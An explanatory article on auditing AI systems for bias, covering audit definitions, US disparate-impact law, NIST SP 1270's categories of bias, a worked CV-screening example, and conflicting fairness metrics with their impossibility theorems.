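# Auditing AI Systems for Bias

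## What a bias audit is

A bias audit is a systematic, documented test of whether an AI system's results or errors differ between groups of people, judged against a stated standard. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists investigations that uncovered biased outcomes in hiring, tenant screening, criminal justice and public health. Some led to lawsuits, and some led to the recall or redesign of the system.

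Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, traces bias audits to the 1960s, when social scientists began checking whether American employers and lenders obeyed the new civil rights laws. One common design is the paired test, in which researchers submit inputs that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the name on a job application, and compare the replies. An early case involving software concerned bias against airlines. Competitors of American Airlines noticed that their flights kept disappearing from the search results of SABRE, the booking system that American had built for travel agents. They compiled the evidence, the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983, and the board eventually banned what it called "display bias".

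The word "audit" is used loosely in this field. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that lawmakers who write it into a statute may mean a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) distinguishes a bias audit, which narrowly tests one hypothesis about a system, from a regulatory inspection, which covers a whole system's compliance with the rules and may include a bias audit. Because a bias audit is narrow, a system that shows no difference between men and women in one may still treat older applicants worse.

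Raji and colleagues describe an audit as a comparison of a product's actual behaviour with clearly stated expectations. Without agreement on those expectations, two competent analysts can disagree about the same data. This happened with COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The newsroom ProPublica reported racial disparities in its false alarms that disadvantaged Black defendants, and the developer answered that the tool met a different criterion of fairness. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, take the episode as evidence that an audit depends on its criteria as well as its statistics.

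### Three meanings of "bias"

Statisticians, lawyers and social scientists mean different things by "bias". *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes these meanings.

In statistics, bias is systematic error, which distorts results in a consistent way. Random error can distort any single result but balances out on average. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy is biased in this sense, even though the error is the same for everyone.

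In law, bias means unlawful discrimination, and US courts generally recognise two forms. Disparate treatment is treating a person less favourably because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms people who share a protected attribute. An employer that sets its software to mark down women commits disparate treatment. If the software instead marks down career gaps, and that rule happens to exclude far more women than men, the issue is disparate impact.

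The remaining sense of bias is social disadvantage. Institutions can favour some groups and hold others back because most people follow the existing rules, even if no one is consciously prejudiced. Software that learns from such an institution's records can reproduce the pattern with very little statistical error. If a firm has seldom promoted women, a program that accurately predicts its promotions will rate women low. NIST also sorts the sources of bias, as distinct from its meanings, into systemic, statistical and human.

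A bias audit measures a difference between groups. Establishing which of these senses of "bias" applies requires further evidence, and the legal sense requires the most.

### From a disparity to a legal finding

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, covers disparate impact. The employer had required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disqualified Black workers at a higher rate, and neither had much to do with job performance. The court ruled against the employer even though the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination.

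A claim that reaches trial now goes through three steps under the statute, as set out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion. First, the complaining party must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer may then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer proves that, the complaining party can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

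An audit bears mostly on the first step, and may not be enough to complete it. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery jobs went mainly to nonwhite workers and the other jobs mainly to white ones. The Supreme Court held that these figures were not enough, because the workers had to identify the specific practice responsible. An audit of a single screening tool comes closer to meeting this requirement than a headcount does, since it covers one practice. Whether the tool measures anything the job requires is a separate question. The best-known numerical threshold also applies to the first step. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

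How much a disparity should count is now disputed. In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel calls the guidelines unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) applies them, because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of the employer's likely intent. In the office's view, a practice need only rationally serve a valid business purpose, and plaintiffs can succeed only against practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires, and that AI screeners can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain.

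National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. The guidelines are at more immediate risk. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC's proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review, and the National Law Review gave January 2027 as the projected effective date.

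A violation of the law can also occur when group comparisons show no disparity. Many claims under the Americans with Disabilities Act concern "screen out", in which an individual loses a job opportunity because a disability lowered their performance on an assessment. Schwartz and colleagues warn that checking whether groups perform equally well may not detect screen out, and that reasonable accommodation is still needed after a gap between groups is removed.

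### Impact assessments and benchmark scores

An impact assessment is broader and less strictly defined than an audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute divides it into a risk assessment, which the makers or buyers of a system usually carry out before using it, and an impact evaluation, which researchers or policymakers carry out afterwards. The Canadian government's algorithmic impact assessment is a risk assessment, and a Stanford evaluation of a child-welfare risk tool in Allegheny County is an impact evaluation. An impact assessment of a CV screener might cover whether the company should automate the task at all, or what a rejected applicant can do about a mistake. An auditor would take the screener as it is and measure whom it selects.

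A benchmark score is narrower than an audit. Developers get the score by running a model on a fixed set of test cases, typically before release. Vadlamani and colleagues object that a deployed system also includes data pipelines, other software and users whose behaviour changes. A benchmark may also not distinguish between groups at all. Raji and colleagues report that NIST ran its regular test of commercial face recognition for years without measuring demographic differences, and so overlooked that systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. A good score on a test that does cover groups can still mislead. The face recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while facing lawsuits over how it had obtained its photographs.

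### Who carries out the audit

Some auditors work inside the company that built or uses the system. They usually have the most access and can test the system before release. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would call a product team's examination of its own work an evaluation or an assurance exercise, not an audit. Other auditors are consultants or firms that the company hires, with whatever access the contract allows. The rest are academics, journalists and campaigning organisations outside the company. They often work without its consent and have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but can't see inside the system. Metaxa regards this last arrangement as the typical AI audit and contrasts it with a financial audit, where the company has to hand over its records.

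Writers also distinguish first-, second- and third-party audits, but they define these terms differently. Raji and colleagues' example of a third party is a non-profit that Facebook engaged to examine its entry into Myanmar, and they note that work by journalists and academics does not conventionally count as auditing. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contractual tie to the developer. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Working it out* uses "second party" for the auditor that New York City's hiring law requires an employer to engage. It is safer to say who did the work and who paid for it, since an auditor's independence depends partly on these facts.

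### The steps of an audit

A hypothetical company uses software to screen CVs from two groups of applicants, A and B. An auditor would proceed roughly as follows.

1. Choose the system and the decision. A screener may produce scores, rankings and a shortlist. Here the decision is whether an applicant gets onto the shortlist.
2. Name the harm. For a job applicant it is the loss of an interview they deserved. With software that flags people for fraud investigation, the harm falls on those it flags by mistake, so a different error matters.
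3. Choose the groups. These usually follow protected attributes, and may include intersectional groups, which combine two or more attributes. *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial face-analysis products by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found the most errors for darker-skinned women, a result that needed sex and skin type together.
4. Choose the metric and the standard. One option is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, with four-fifths as the threshold.
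5. Obtain the data. The auditor needs each applicant's group and the system's decision. To count errors, the auditor also needs a label, the recorded outcome against which to test the system.
6. Run the test. This means calculating the metric for each group and estimating whether chance could account for the difference.
7. Report the result, along with the scope of the test, the threshold and any weaknesses in the data.

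An auditor who leaves the fourth step until after the sixth may well find a metric that gives the preferred answer. When a company has made these choices itself, part of the auditor's job is to check them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which deals with New York City's law, has auditors review how the company defined its tool, which dataset it used, how it collected demographic information and how it calculated its ratios. The company must also have made someone accountable for the risk of disparate impact before the audit began.

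### A worked example

Suppose the invented company receives 800 applications and the auditor knows for certain which applicants are qualified. Real labels are rarely this reliable. The upper part of the table shows the number of people in each category, and the lower part shows the rates that auditors use, calculated from those counts.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 200 |
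| Qualified | 300 | 60 |
| Unqualified | 300 | 140 |
| Qualified and selected | 240 | 48 |
| Unqualified and selected | 60 | 28 |
| All selected | 300 | 76 |
| Base rate (qualified ÷ applicants) | 50% | 30% |
| Selection rate (all selected ÷ applicants) | 50% | 38% |
| True positive rate (qualified and selected ÷ qualified) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (unqualified and selected ÷ unqualified) | 20% | 20% |
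| Positive predictive value (qualified and selected ÷ all selected) | 80% | 63% |

The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the property the system predicts (here, being qualified). It describes the applicants and does not depend on the software. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. An auditor who knows each applicant's group can calculate it without knowing who is qualified, so it is by far the easiest of these figures to obtain.

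The next two rates require the label. "Positive" means that the system marked the person as having the property, which here means that it selected them. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants that the screener selected, which was 240 of 300 in group A and 48 of 60 in group B. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants that it selected, which was 60 of 300 in group A and 28 of 140 in group B.

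Positive predictive value is the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified, which is what a manager about to interview them would want to know. For group A it is 240 out of 300. This matches the true positive rate only by coincidence, because the 300 here are the selected applicants, whereas for the true positive rate they were the qualified ones. For group B it is 48 out of 76. That group has 140 unqualified applicants and 60 qualified ones, so a false positive rate of 20% puts 28 unqualified people on the shortlist with the 48 qualified.

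## How NIST classifies the sources of bias

The rates in the worked example show how two groups fared, but not why. The cause might lie in the schools the applicants went to, the data used to build the screener or the habits of the recruiters who use it, and each would need a different remedy. NIST Special Publication 1270 (SP 1270), published in March 2022 (Schwartz et al.), sorts these causes into three categories. The guidance is voluntary. It sets no legal standard, and following it gives a company no defence in court.

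### The draft and the comments

Schwartz, Down and colleagues (2021) had published a draft, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, the previous June. The law firm Perkins Coie summarised the draft's approach as three stages: pre-design, design and development, and deployment. NIST (2021) invited comments until 10 September and received more than fifty, from software companies, health insurers, civil rights groups and individual researchers.

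The final version's section on discrimination law responds to those comments. In NIST's announcement, Schwartz described the main change as a new emphasis on the society in which people use AI, which many commenters had urged. Other changes match commenters' requests and were probably made because of them. The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, had asked for a fourth stage after deployment. The final version has a fourth stage, but it consists of testing throughout a system's life. Commenters had also asked NIST to group the biases in its long alphabetical glossary, and a chart now does so.

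NIST did not accept every objection. The draft had defined bias as the degree to which a value "deviates from the truth", a definition it attributed to the International Organization for Standardization. In a comment that NIST published, the data governance specialist Kathy Rondon pointed out that the truth may itself be discriminatory, in which case a system could perpetuate the discrimination without counting as biased. Two other commenters could not find the wording in the standard that NIST had cited. NIST kept the definition, with a warning that the statistical view of bias does not cover all the risks.

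### Three categories of bias

Systemic bias is social disadvantage that institutions and societies produce. One subtype, institutional bias, arises from an organisation's rules or norms. Another, historical bias, consists of long-standing prejudices that a society has built into its records and customs. Schwartz and colleagues also include everyday infrastructure that designers did not make accessible. By this definition, an online application form that a blind person cannot use is an example of systemic bias.

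Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative data and from the way an algorithm processes data. In representation bias, some subgroups are poorly sampled, so patterns estimated from one population don't hold in another. In measurement bias, the recorded variables are poor proxies for what the developer wants to know. A feedback loop can make either problem worse. For example, people who speak English as a second language are less likely to use a voice assistant. If the developer retrains the assistant on data from its most frequent users, it will continue to work badly for second-language speakers.

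Human bias is systematic error in people's thinking. It can be individual, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to prefer information that fits one's beliefs. It can also occur in groups, such as when a team falls for the sunk cost fallacy and continues with a flawed product because it has already spent so much on it. Schwartz and colleagues stress that most of these biases are unconscious, so telling people about them does not give people control over them.

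One system can contain all three kinds of bias. Schwartz and colleagues describe a hiring tool that estimates "employment suitability", which nobody can measure directly, from variables such as time spent in previous jobs. The tool might also use the distance from an applicant's home to the workplace, because people with long commutes are more likely to quit. These variables are only proxies, which introduces statistical bias. They also carry systemic bias, because where people live, and whether they have had reliable transport to keep a job, already reflects social disadvantage. If a recruiter then treats the score as more objective than her own reading of the CV, she adds human bias, and may reject a distant applicant she might otherwise have given a chance.

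An audit that compares selection rates would detect the combined effect but not separate the causes. To separate them, the auditor would have to examine the variables, find out where they came from and watch how recruiters use the score.

### Four stages in a system's life

The final version divides the life of an AI system into four stages and describes each one. The table lists questions that an auditor could draw from those descriptions.

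| Stage | What happens | What an auditor should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-design | The organisation defines the problem, decides whether AI is the answer and identifies data | Who made these decisions, and did anyone consider not building the system? |
| Design and development | The team chooses or builds a model, trains it and tries to reduce bias | Which sources of bias did the team identify, and what limits did it set before release? |
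| Deployment | The organisation releases the system and people use it | Do they use it for the purpose, and on the people, it was designed for? |
| Test and evaluation | Testing continues through all the other stages | Has the model, its data or its use changed since the last test? |

The cycle can start again at any point. When a company buys a model and retrains it on its own records, Schwartz and colleagues want the company and the developer to assess it for bias together. An audit done before the retraining describes a model the company no longer uses.

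Using software for a new purpose can have the same effect, even if the software itself doesn't change. Several major US cities used an algorithm to help allocate housing to homeless people. Its developers had designed it for initial screening, but some cities used it as a full assessment, and the developers began phasing it out. The Chicago Police Department also stopped using an algorithm that predicted who might be involved in gun violence, citing unintended use and misapplication.

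Civil rights groups thought the draft paid too little attention to the first stage. In a joint comment, 20 organisations argued that NIST had failed to ask whether some technology should exist at all. The draft had also advised developers to abandon fraudulent or pseudoscientific tools "in extreme cases". One of the organisations, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, objected separately that these cases were typical in policing. The final version keeps the advice but no longer calls the cases extreme.

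### Three problem areas

Schwartz and colleagues then discuss three areas in which bias is hard to manage: datasets, testing and human factors. Developers tend to use datasets that are easy to get, such as those from social media or online questionnaires, and so leave out people who don't take part in them. Women, disabled people and indigenous populations are consistently underrepresented. Records may also have more gaps for marginalised groups, so a developer who deletes incomplete entries can remove more people from those groups.

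An auditor should therefore ask where the data came from, whom it leaves out and what the developer did with missing values. Checking that the developer removed protected attributes is not enough, because a model can infer race from a postcode and gender from browsing history. Even a balanced sample can be biased. The 20 organisations argued that no unbiased dataset exists for American policing because the records reflect biased decisions about whom to stop and arrest, so collecting more records would not help.

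NIST calls the second area TEVV, short for test, evaluation, validation and verification. The main question here is how anyone knows what the right answer is. An auditor should ask whether the system measures what its maker claims, which is called construct validity. The German public broadcaster BR24 examined software marketed as assessing job candidates' personalities from their voices, words, gestures and facial expressions. Candidates got higher scores when they wore glasses or had a bookshelf behind them. An auditor who compared men's and women's average scores might have found no difference and missed that the scores meant very little.

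The auditor should also ask how realistic the tests were, whether the developer broke the results down by group and how many models it tried before reporting one. With enough attempts, one model may look accurate by luck, a problem called data dredging. According to FedScoop's *NIST takes socio-technical approach to AI bias en route to management standard*, an error of even 3% to 4% in a test dataset can reduce a model's performance on real data. Schwartz and colleagues add that TEVV looks for problems after the fact and is no substitute for a well-designed experiment.

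A developer who finds bias can change the training data, alter the training process or adjust the finished model's outputs. Most of these methods use information about people's group membership. In regulated fields such as lending and employment, using this information can create a risk of disparate treatment, so practitioners there are more likely to change the input variables or the model's settings. An auditor who recommends a correction needs to check that it is lawful.

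The third area, human factors, concerns who makes the decisions and how. Developers with similar backgrounds tend to make similar misjudgements, according to research that Schwartz and colleagues cite. They recommend involving people from different professions and from the communities that a system affects. They also borrow a practice from banking called effective challenge, in which experts with the authority to demand changes question a model's design. An auditor can ask for the record of such challenges, because a review in which nobody with that authority ever objected may have been a formality.

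### Why an accurate system can still do harm

Schwartz and colleagues write that AI technologies "can be perfectly accurate and still contribute to harmful outcomes". One reason is that accuracy is always measured against a chosen target. A model that accurately predicts what patients will cost can still underestimate how much care some of them need.

Harm can also arise when an algorithm does what its designers intended. In a field test that Schwartz and colleagues describe, researchers ran an advertisement promoting careers in science and technology, a field short of women. The algorithm that placed the advertisement was designed to keep costs down. Advertisers pay more to reach women, who make more household purchasing decisions, so the algorithm showed the advertisement to over 20% more men than women. The gap was widest between the ages of 25 and 54. An auditor reading the code would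 have found a rule for saving money but nothing about gender. Counting who saw the advertisement could have revealed the disparity, but the auditor would have needed to know about advertising prices to explain it.

Brendan Quinlivan of the AI company CalypsoAI argued in his comment on the draft that reducing bias often appears to make a system less accurate. If the training data contains harmful patterns, models that reproduce them will score best, and correcting the patterns will lower the score. Schwartz and colleagues cite research showing that a system can be less biased and still perform well. The two positions are compatible because measured accuracy depends on the labels. If an employer's past ratings undervalued women, a model that departs from those ratings will be scored as less accurate but may be better at identifying good workers.

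### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Many organisations try to guard against biased software by having a person review its output, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. Schwartz and colleagues note that official guidance on medical devices, automated driving and military AI relies on such human intervention. They say that depending on professionals to restrain automated processes in complex social systems is "not a viable approach".

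They argue that a doctor reviewing a diagnostic tool's output understands medicine but usually had no part in designing the tool and has no training in overseeing it. Under pressure, she may defer to the tool because it seems objective. She may also accept its advice only when it fits her existing beliefs, a habit called selective adherence. Developers, in turn, may assume that the experts' own methods are better tested than they are, so each side relies on the other to catch errors.

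For example, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project reported that police officers in New York edited photographs before running face recognition searches, sometimes replacing a person's features with those from another photograph. The officers then chose a match by hand from a list of hundreds. A laboratory test of the software would not detect either practice.

There is stronger evidence for distrusting untested oversight than for believing that human review makes things worse. Most research on people working with automated systems predates the wide use of machine learning. Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote SP 1270, told FedScoop that nobody knows whether human and machine biases weaken or amplify each other.

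An auditor can investigate this by measuring the final decisions as well as the software's recommendations. Suppose the software recommends 40% of applicants from each of two groups, and recruiters then overturn rejections more often for one group than for the other. An audit of the software alone would miss the resulting disparity.

### Disability and screening out

Comparing groups works least well for disability, because it can miss an individual who is screened out. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people individually, and disabilities vary so much that two people with the same condition may need different adjustments. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that an algorithm may violate the act by screening out one person even if it tends to rate disabled people highly as a group.

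A hypothetical video interview selects 40% of applicants without disabilities and 20 of the 50 applicants with disabilities, also 40%. One of the 30 rejected applicants has a stammer, and she failed only because the software could not transcribe her answers. If the software had transcribed them, the group's selection rate would have been 42%. No test of group rates would flag such a small change, but she may still have a valid claim.

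Brookings' *The EEOC wants to make AI hiring fairer for people with disabilities* gives further examples from the EEOC's 2022 guidance. A language model might mark down a candidate for a gap in employment while they were being treated for a disability. A personality test that asks how optimistic people are might exclude qualified candidates with depression.

To find such cases, an auditor has to check whether the assessment requires speech, sight, speed or steady eye contact, and whether the job requires the same. The auditor also has to check whether applicants can ask for another format and get it in time. Correcting the algorithm's scores will often not help someone who cannot use the interface. The Partnership on Employment and Accessible Technology (PEAT, 2021) commented on the draft and later worked with NIST to develop voluntary guidance for employers. Digital Government Hub's *AI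 & Inclusive Hiring Framework* describes the guidance as ten focus areas, covering matters such as accessibility and legal compliance.

### Are the categories too broad to test against?

Many commenters found the draft hard to apply. The National Fair Housing Alliance said it lacked actionable steps for identifying or mitigating bias. The Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance, a trade association, asked how anyone could manage bias without a way to measure or classify it. The defence contractor Leidos noted that the draft had no actual metrics for validation. The Center for Democracy & Technology thought a universal approach was a poor fit for fields such as criminal justice and lending, where anti-discrimination law matters most.

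These comments concerned the draft, and NIST partly addressed them in the final version, which has passages on fairness metrics, methods of correction and governance. However, it does not choose among the metrics or set a threshold. Its new chart names 51 biases, of which 24 are statistical, 24 are human and only three are systemic, even though NIST considers systemic bias neglected. "Inherited bias" and "error propagation" have the same definition in the glossary, as do "concept drift" and "emergent bias", so two auditors could correctly give the same fault different names.

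Schwartz said in NIST's announcement that organisations often default to "overly technical solutions", which do not capture a system's effects on society. NIST therefore takes a broad, socio-technical approach, which treats a system as the software together with the people, institutions and setting around it. A model that is harmless in one setting may be damaging in another, so a single test of the software could not cover both. Cynthia Khoo of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology told FedScoop that a broad framework was appropriate because more specific guidance was to follow. She added that the framework would have to be judged by whether it prevented harmful systems.

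The categories in NIST SP 1270 help an auditor decide what to examine or find the causes of a known disparity, but they do not specify how large a disparity is acceptable. A company cannot pass or fail SP 1270, so an audit report that claims compliance with it should include the metric and threshold the auditor used.

### Caveats, and the guidance on audits

Schwartz and colleagues consider zero risk unattainable and do not claim that their recommendations will eliminate bias. They write that no technique, alone or combined with others, is a cure. They acknowledge that methods for measuring socio-technical factors are still at an early stage.

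NIST is also cautious about audits. The word can refer to a company's internal checks on its models, a method adapted from financial auditing, or general documentation and transparency. NIST says that audits can be effective, but that their quality varies and experts disagree on how to do them. It therefore left the subject to future documents connected with the AI RMF, its voluntary risk management framework.

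NIST quoted, with apparent approval, two researchers' argument that the public needs "suitably expert auditors" to vouch for AI and does not need to trust each system individually. The Center for Democracy & Technology had objected to this argument when it appeared in the draft, writing that marginalised communities may not trust such experts and may be better than auditors at noticing bias that affects them.

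NIST published the framework in January 2023, the month its AI series began. It now advises reading SP 1270, by Schwartz and colleagues, alongside the other publications in that series. NIST's web page on harmful bias, *AI Research* (2020), still listed only SP 1270 when it was updated in February 2025, and NIST described the publication there as "a first step forward".

More recent draft guidance from NIST covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models, a narrower subject than bias audits. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance welcomed NIST's effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed the letter with 17 other groups, reports that the coalition asked NIST to make civil rights principles an explicit requirement and to encourage separate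 benchmarks for fields such as housing and lending.

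## Fairness metrics and why they conflict

SP 1270 leaves the choice of metric to the auditor, and that choice can decide the result. In the worked example, the CV screener treats groups A and B alike by true positive rate but not by selection rate. Researchers have formalized these and several other comparisons as fairness criteria.

Three symbols are enough to write most fairness metrics. Y is the label, which is 1 if a person truly has the property (here, being qualified) and 0 otherwise. Ŷ is the system's decision, which is 1 if it selects the person. G is the person's group. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) is the probability that the system selects a person, given that the person is qualified and belongs to group A.

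### Criteria that compare groups

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

It protects a group's share of the opportunities, whatever the label says about its members. The screener selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B, so it fails. The impact ratio expresses the same gap as a fraction:

Impact ratio of B = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B) ÷ P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A)

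Group A has the highest rate, so its rate is the denominator, and the ratio is 0.38 ÷ 0.50, or 0.76. Neither measure depends on whether the system picks the right people. The company could raise the ratio to 0.80 by adding any four rejected applicants from group B to the shortlist, qualified or not. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes demographic parity as well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

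Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

This protects qualified people from wrongful rejection. Equalized odds adds a second requirement, equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The addition matters most when a positive decision harms the person it is about, as when software flags someone for fraud. The screener selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups, so it meets both criteria. Chouldechova calls equalized odds "error rate balance" and states it using the false negative rate, which is 1 minus the true positive rate.

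Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Predictive parity is meant to ensure that a decision means the same thing for each group. Of the applicants the screener shortlists, 80% from group A are qualified, compared with 63% from group B. A manager who notices this may start to discount every shortlisted applicant from group B, including the 48 who are qualified.

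Calibration extends the idea from yes-or-no decisions to scores. For every score s, people who receive it should be equally likely to have the property:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter version in which that probability must also equal the score, so 70% of the people who score 0.7 must have the property.

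A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once someone sets a cutoff. Suppose a different screener shortlists everyone who scores 0.6 or 0.9, and both scores are accurate for both groups. From group A, it shortlists 200 people who scored 0.9 and 100 who scored 0.6, of whom 240 (80%) are qualified. From group B, it shortlists 20 people who scored 0.9 and 40 who scored 0.6, of whom 42 (70%) are qualified. The percentages differ because two-thirds of group B's shortlist scored 0.6, compared with one-third of group A's.

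### Criteria that compare individuals

A system can satisfy any of these criteria and still treat one person badly. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. For any two applicants i and j, their chances of selection may differ by no more than the distance between them:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | i) − P(Ŷ = 1 | j)| ≤ d(i, j)

The protection depends on how someone chooses d, the measure of how much two applicants differ in ways that matter for the job. If the company counts a two-year career gap as a large difference, the screener can mark down every parent who took one without breaking the rule.

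Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to another group. For an applicant from group B with CV x, it can be written as:

P(Ŷ[G→A] = 1 | x, G = B) = P(Ŷ[G→B] = 1 | x, G = B)

Here Ŷ[G→A] is the decision the applicant would have received as a member of group A. Nobody can observe that decision, so the auditor needs a causal model, an explicit account of which facts about a person depend on group membership. A paired test is simpler because the auditor changes only the name on the CV. In a causal model where women's career gaps result partly from their sex, the auditor has to change the gaps too. Two auditors with different causal models can therefore disagree about the same screener.

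| Criterion | Result for the screener | Data the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 50% and 38%, fails | Group and decision for every applicant |
| Impact ratio | 0.76, below four-fifths | Group and decision for every applicant |
| Equal opportunity | 80% and 80%, holds | Group and decision for every qualified applicant, including those rejected |
| Equalized odds | 80% and 20% in both groups, holds | Group, decision and label for every applicant |
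| Predictive parity | 80% and 63%, fails | Group and label for those selected |
| Calibration | Unknown without scores | Group, score and label |
| Individual fairness | Unknown from group totals | Full applications and a measure of similarity |
| Counterfactual fairness | Unknown from group totals | Full applications and a causal model |

An employer usually learns how well people perform only if it hires them. It may therefore have some of the labels it needs to measure predictive parity but lack those for equal opportunity, which depends on how many good applicants it turned away.

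### How the rates constrain one another

The screener meets equalized odds but fails predictive parity. No adjustment would let it meet both unless its predictions were nearly perfect, because a formula connects the rates within any one group.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. It has pN qualified members, and the screener selects TPR × pN of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, the shortlist has (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people for every qualified one. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives:

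False positives = TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The group has (1 − p)N unqualified members. Dividing by that number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

For group A, the formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. For group B, p/(1 − p) is only 0.43, but a positive predictive value of 63% makes the middle term 0.58, so the result is again 0.20.

Suppose the company wants group B's shortlist to be as reliable as group A's, at 80%, while still selecting 80% of the qualified applicants. The false positive rate has to fall to 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 8.6%. The shortlist then has 48 qualified and 12 unqualified people, so the screener selects 60 of 200 applicants. The impact ratio drops from 0.76 to 0.60. The table compares this shortlist with the original and with one that equalises selection rates, keeping group A the same throughout.

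| Group B | Original | Equal positive predictive value | Equal selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Unqualified and selected | 28 | 12 | 52 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.6% | 37% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 80% | 48% |
| Selection rate | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Even the result in the middle column is optimistic, because the developer would have to remove 16 unqualified applicants without losing a qualified one, and raising the cutoff for group B would normally remove some of each. Equalising both the positive predictive value and the false positive rate is impossible here, because selecting 28 unqualified people from group B would mean also selecting 112 qualified ones, and the group has only 60.

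Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, their selection rates match only when TPR equals FPR. A screener like that selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so it is useless for telling them apart.

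### The impossibility theorems

Chouldechova concluded from the formula that when base rates differ, a tool that satisfies predictive parity cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the tool makes no false positives, because the positive predictive value is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups.

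Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem for scores. They set three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, in the strict sense.
- People who have the property receive the same average score in both groups.
- People who lack the property receive the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the two groups have the same base rate. If a group has base rate p, and its average score is x for people with the property and y for people without it, then its overall average score is px + (1 − p)y. Calibration makes this average equal to p. Unless x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction, the equation px + (1 − p)y = p can be rearranged as y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). So if x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same as well.

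Neither exception helps an auditor much. Perfect prediction is rare. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score satisfies the conditions but doesn't distinguish between people, though better scores may also exist. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come very close to meeting all three conditions only in cases close to one of the exceptions. Their theorem holds no matter who or what produces the scores, so replacing the software with a human judge would not avoid the conflict.

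### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers responded to an argument over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), bases the scores on a survey of more than 130 questions, some of which staff answer from official records. Scores of 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

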